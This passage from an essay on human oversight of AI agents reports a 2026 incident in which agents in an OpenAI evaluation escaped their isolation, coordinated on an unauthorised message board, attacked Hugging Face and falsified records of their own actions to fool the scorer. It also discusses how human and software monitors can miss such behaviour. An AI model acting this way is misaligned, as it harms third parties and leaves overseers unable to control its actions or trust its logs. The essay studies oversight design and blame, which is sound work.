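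One objection to requiring proof of accuracy before software is used is that it could protect a bad status quo. Caseworkers without software also make wrong accusations, and nobody requires them to prove their accuracy before they start. An approval can also become outdated when the vendor updates the system. Institutions fail too, as the US aviation regulator did in overseeing pilots' manual flying. Some private uses, such as a firm's invoice processing, will never be put to a public vote.

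However, the most useful part of Green's proposal is that anyone who wants to rely on a supervisor should have to show that she catches errors under her actual working conditions. This standard does not need a vote, and a firm can apply it to a supervisor who watches continuously, one who sees only serious steps, or one whose job has been redesigned.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 tests all four approaches. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a message board OpenAI had not authorised, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in just over five days. About 700 agents took part in an attack on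 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

That is about one message every six seconds, day and night, too fast for one person to read. If each message took 30 seconds to read, keeping up would have required about five people at any hour, or 15 across three shifts. A large company could afford 15 readers, so the number of messages does not by itself rule out human supervision. The bigger problem is that the board was not supposed to exist, so nobody would have known to assign readers to it.

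The incident therefore supports the claim that testing can't foresee every failure, but it doesn't show that a person should watch everything. Reading a random sample might have worked better. If there were 30,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board would have been 4% of them. Someone who read the records of 75 agents chosen at random would then have had about a 95% chance of seeing at least one from the board. She would still have had to draw the sample before the attack ended and recognise what she was reading.

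Software could have read everything, but because the evaluation involved hacking tasks, it would have had to tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones. Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the program that scored them, but they could have misled a human reader too. Researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

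Better working conditions would have helped anyone who had to respond to an alarm, but would not have shown them where to look. Green's standard would have prompted people to ask, before the evaluation began, what evidence OpenAI had that the isolation would hold and that someone would notice if it didn't.

Three outside investigators examined the incident, but only afterwards. They worked at OpenAI over six days without pay, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, says that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. A rule like Green's would make independent scrutiny a condition of running such systems, instead of something a company agrees to after an accident.

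### Who takes the blame

A firm that wants someone to blame for an accident can benefit from having a supervisor, even one who couldn't have prevented it. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

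One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that set off the accident. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error.

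Thirty years later, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring autopilots. They failed to make a fairly simple recovery. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not on this aircraft. Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot had worked, so only the pilots could be said to have failed.

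Elish does not claim that the operators made no mistakes, or that operators always get the blame. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the public heard about it only after months of inquiry, and the manufacturer was blamed. She thinks operators are most likely to be blamed just after a highly publicised accident. Within days of the Uber crash, the local police chief said that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

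The clerk could be blamed in the same way. If the agent sends £90,000 to the wrong supplier, the log will show when she clicked "approve", but not that it was her 800th prompt of the day. It would be fairer to compare her with careful people working in the same conditions. If they catch eight out of ten errors and she catches one, she may deserve some of the blame. If they catch only half in the fourth hour, the firm accepted that rate when it scheduled a five-hour watch.

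### Is it fair to give someone this job?

Dull work is not unfair in itself. Posting invoices by hand is tedious too, and some people would rather have an undemanding job than a stressful one or none. An employer can also pay extra for tedious work. But a clerk who makes an effort can post invoices well and see at the end of the day what she has done. Effort helps a supervisor less than she expects during a long watch, and a day without errors looks the same whether or not she was attentive.

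The arrangement is unfair if the firm knows this and still judges her as if she could catch everything. Her consent isn't enough to make it fair if she doesn't know what share of problems she is likely to catch, or if she would lose her job by refusing. The supplier whose bank details the agent might leak is also treated badly if the firm has told him that a person checks every step.

A supervisor who catches only one error in seven may still be well worth her pay if a single error could cost millions. An employer who wants her for that reason should tell her what share of errors it expects her to catch, keep her periods of monitoring short, and agree in advance not to blame her for the errors she misses. If it would not hire her on those terms, it probably wants her mainly for appearances or to have someone to blame.
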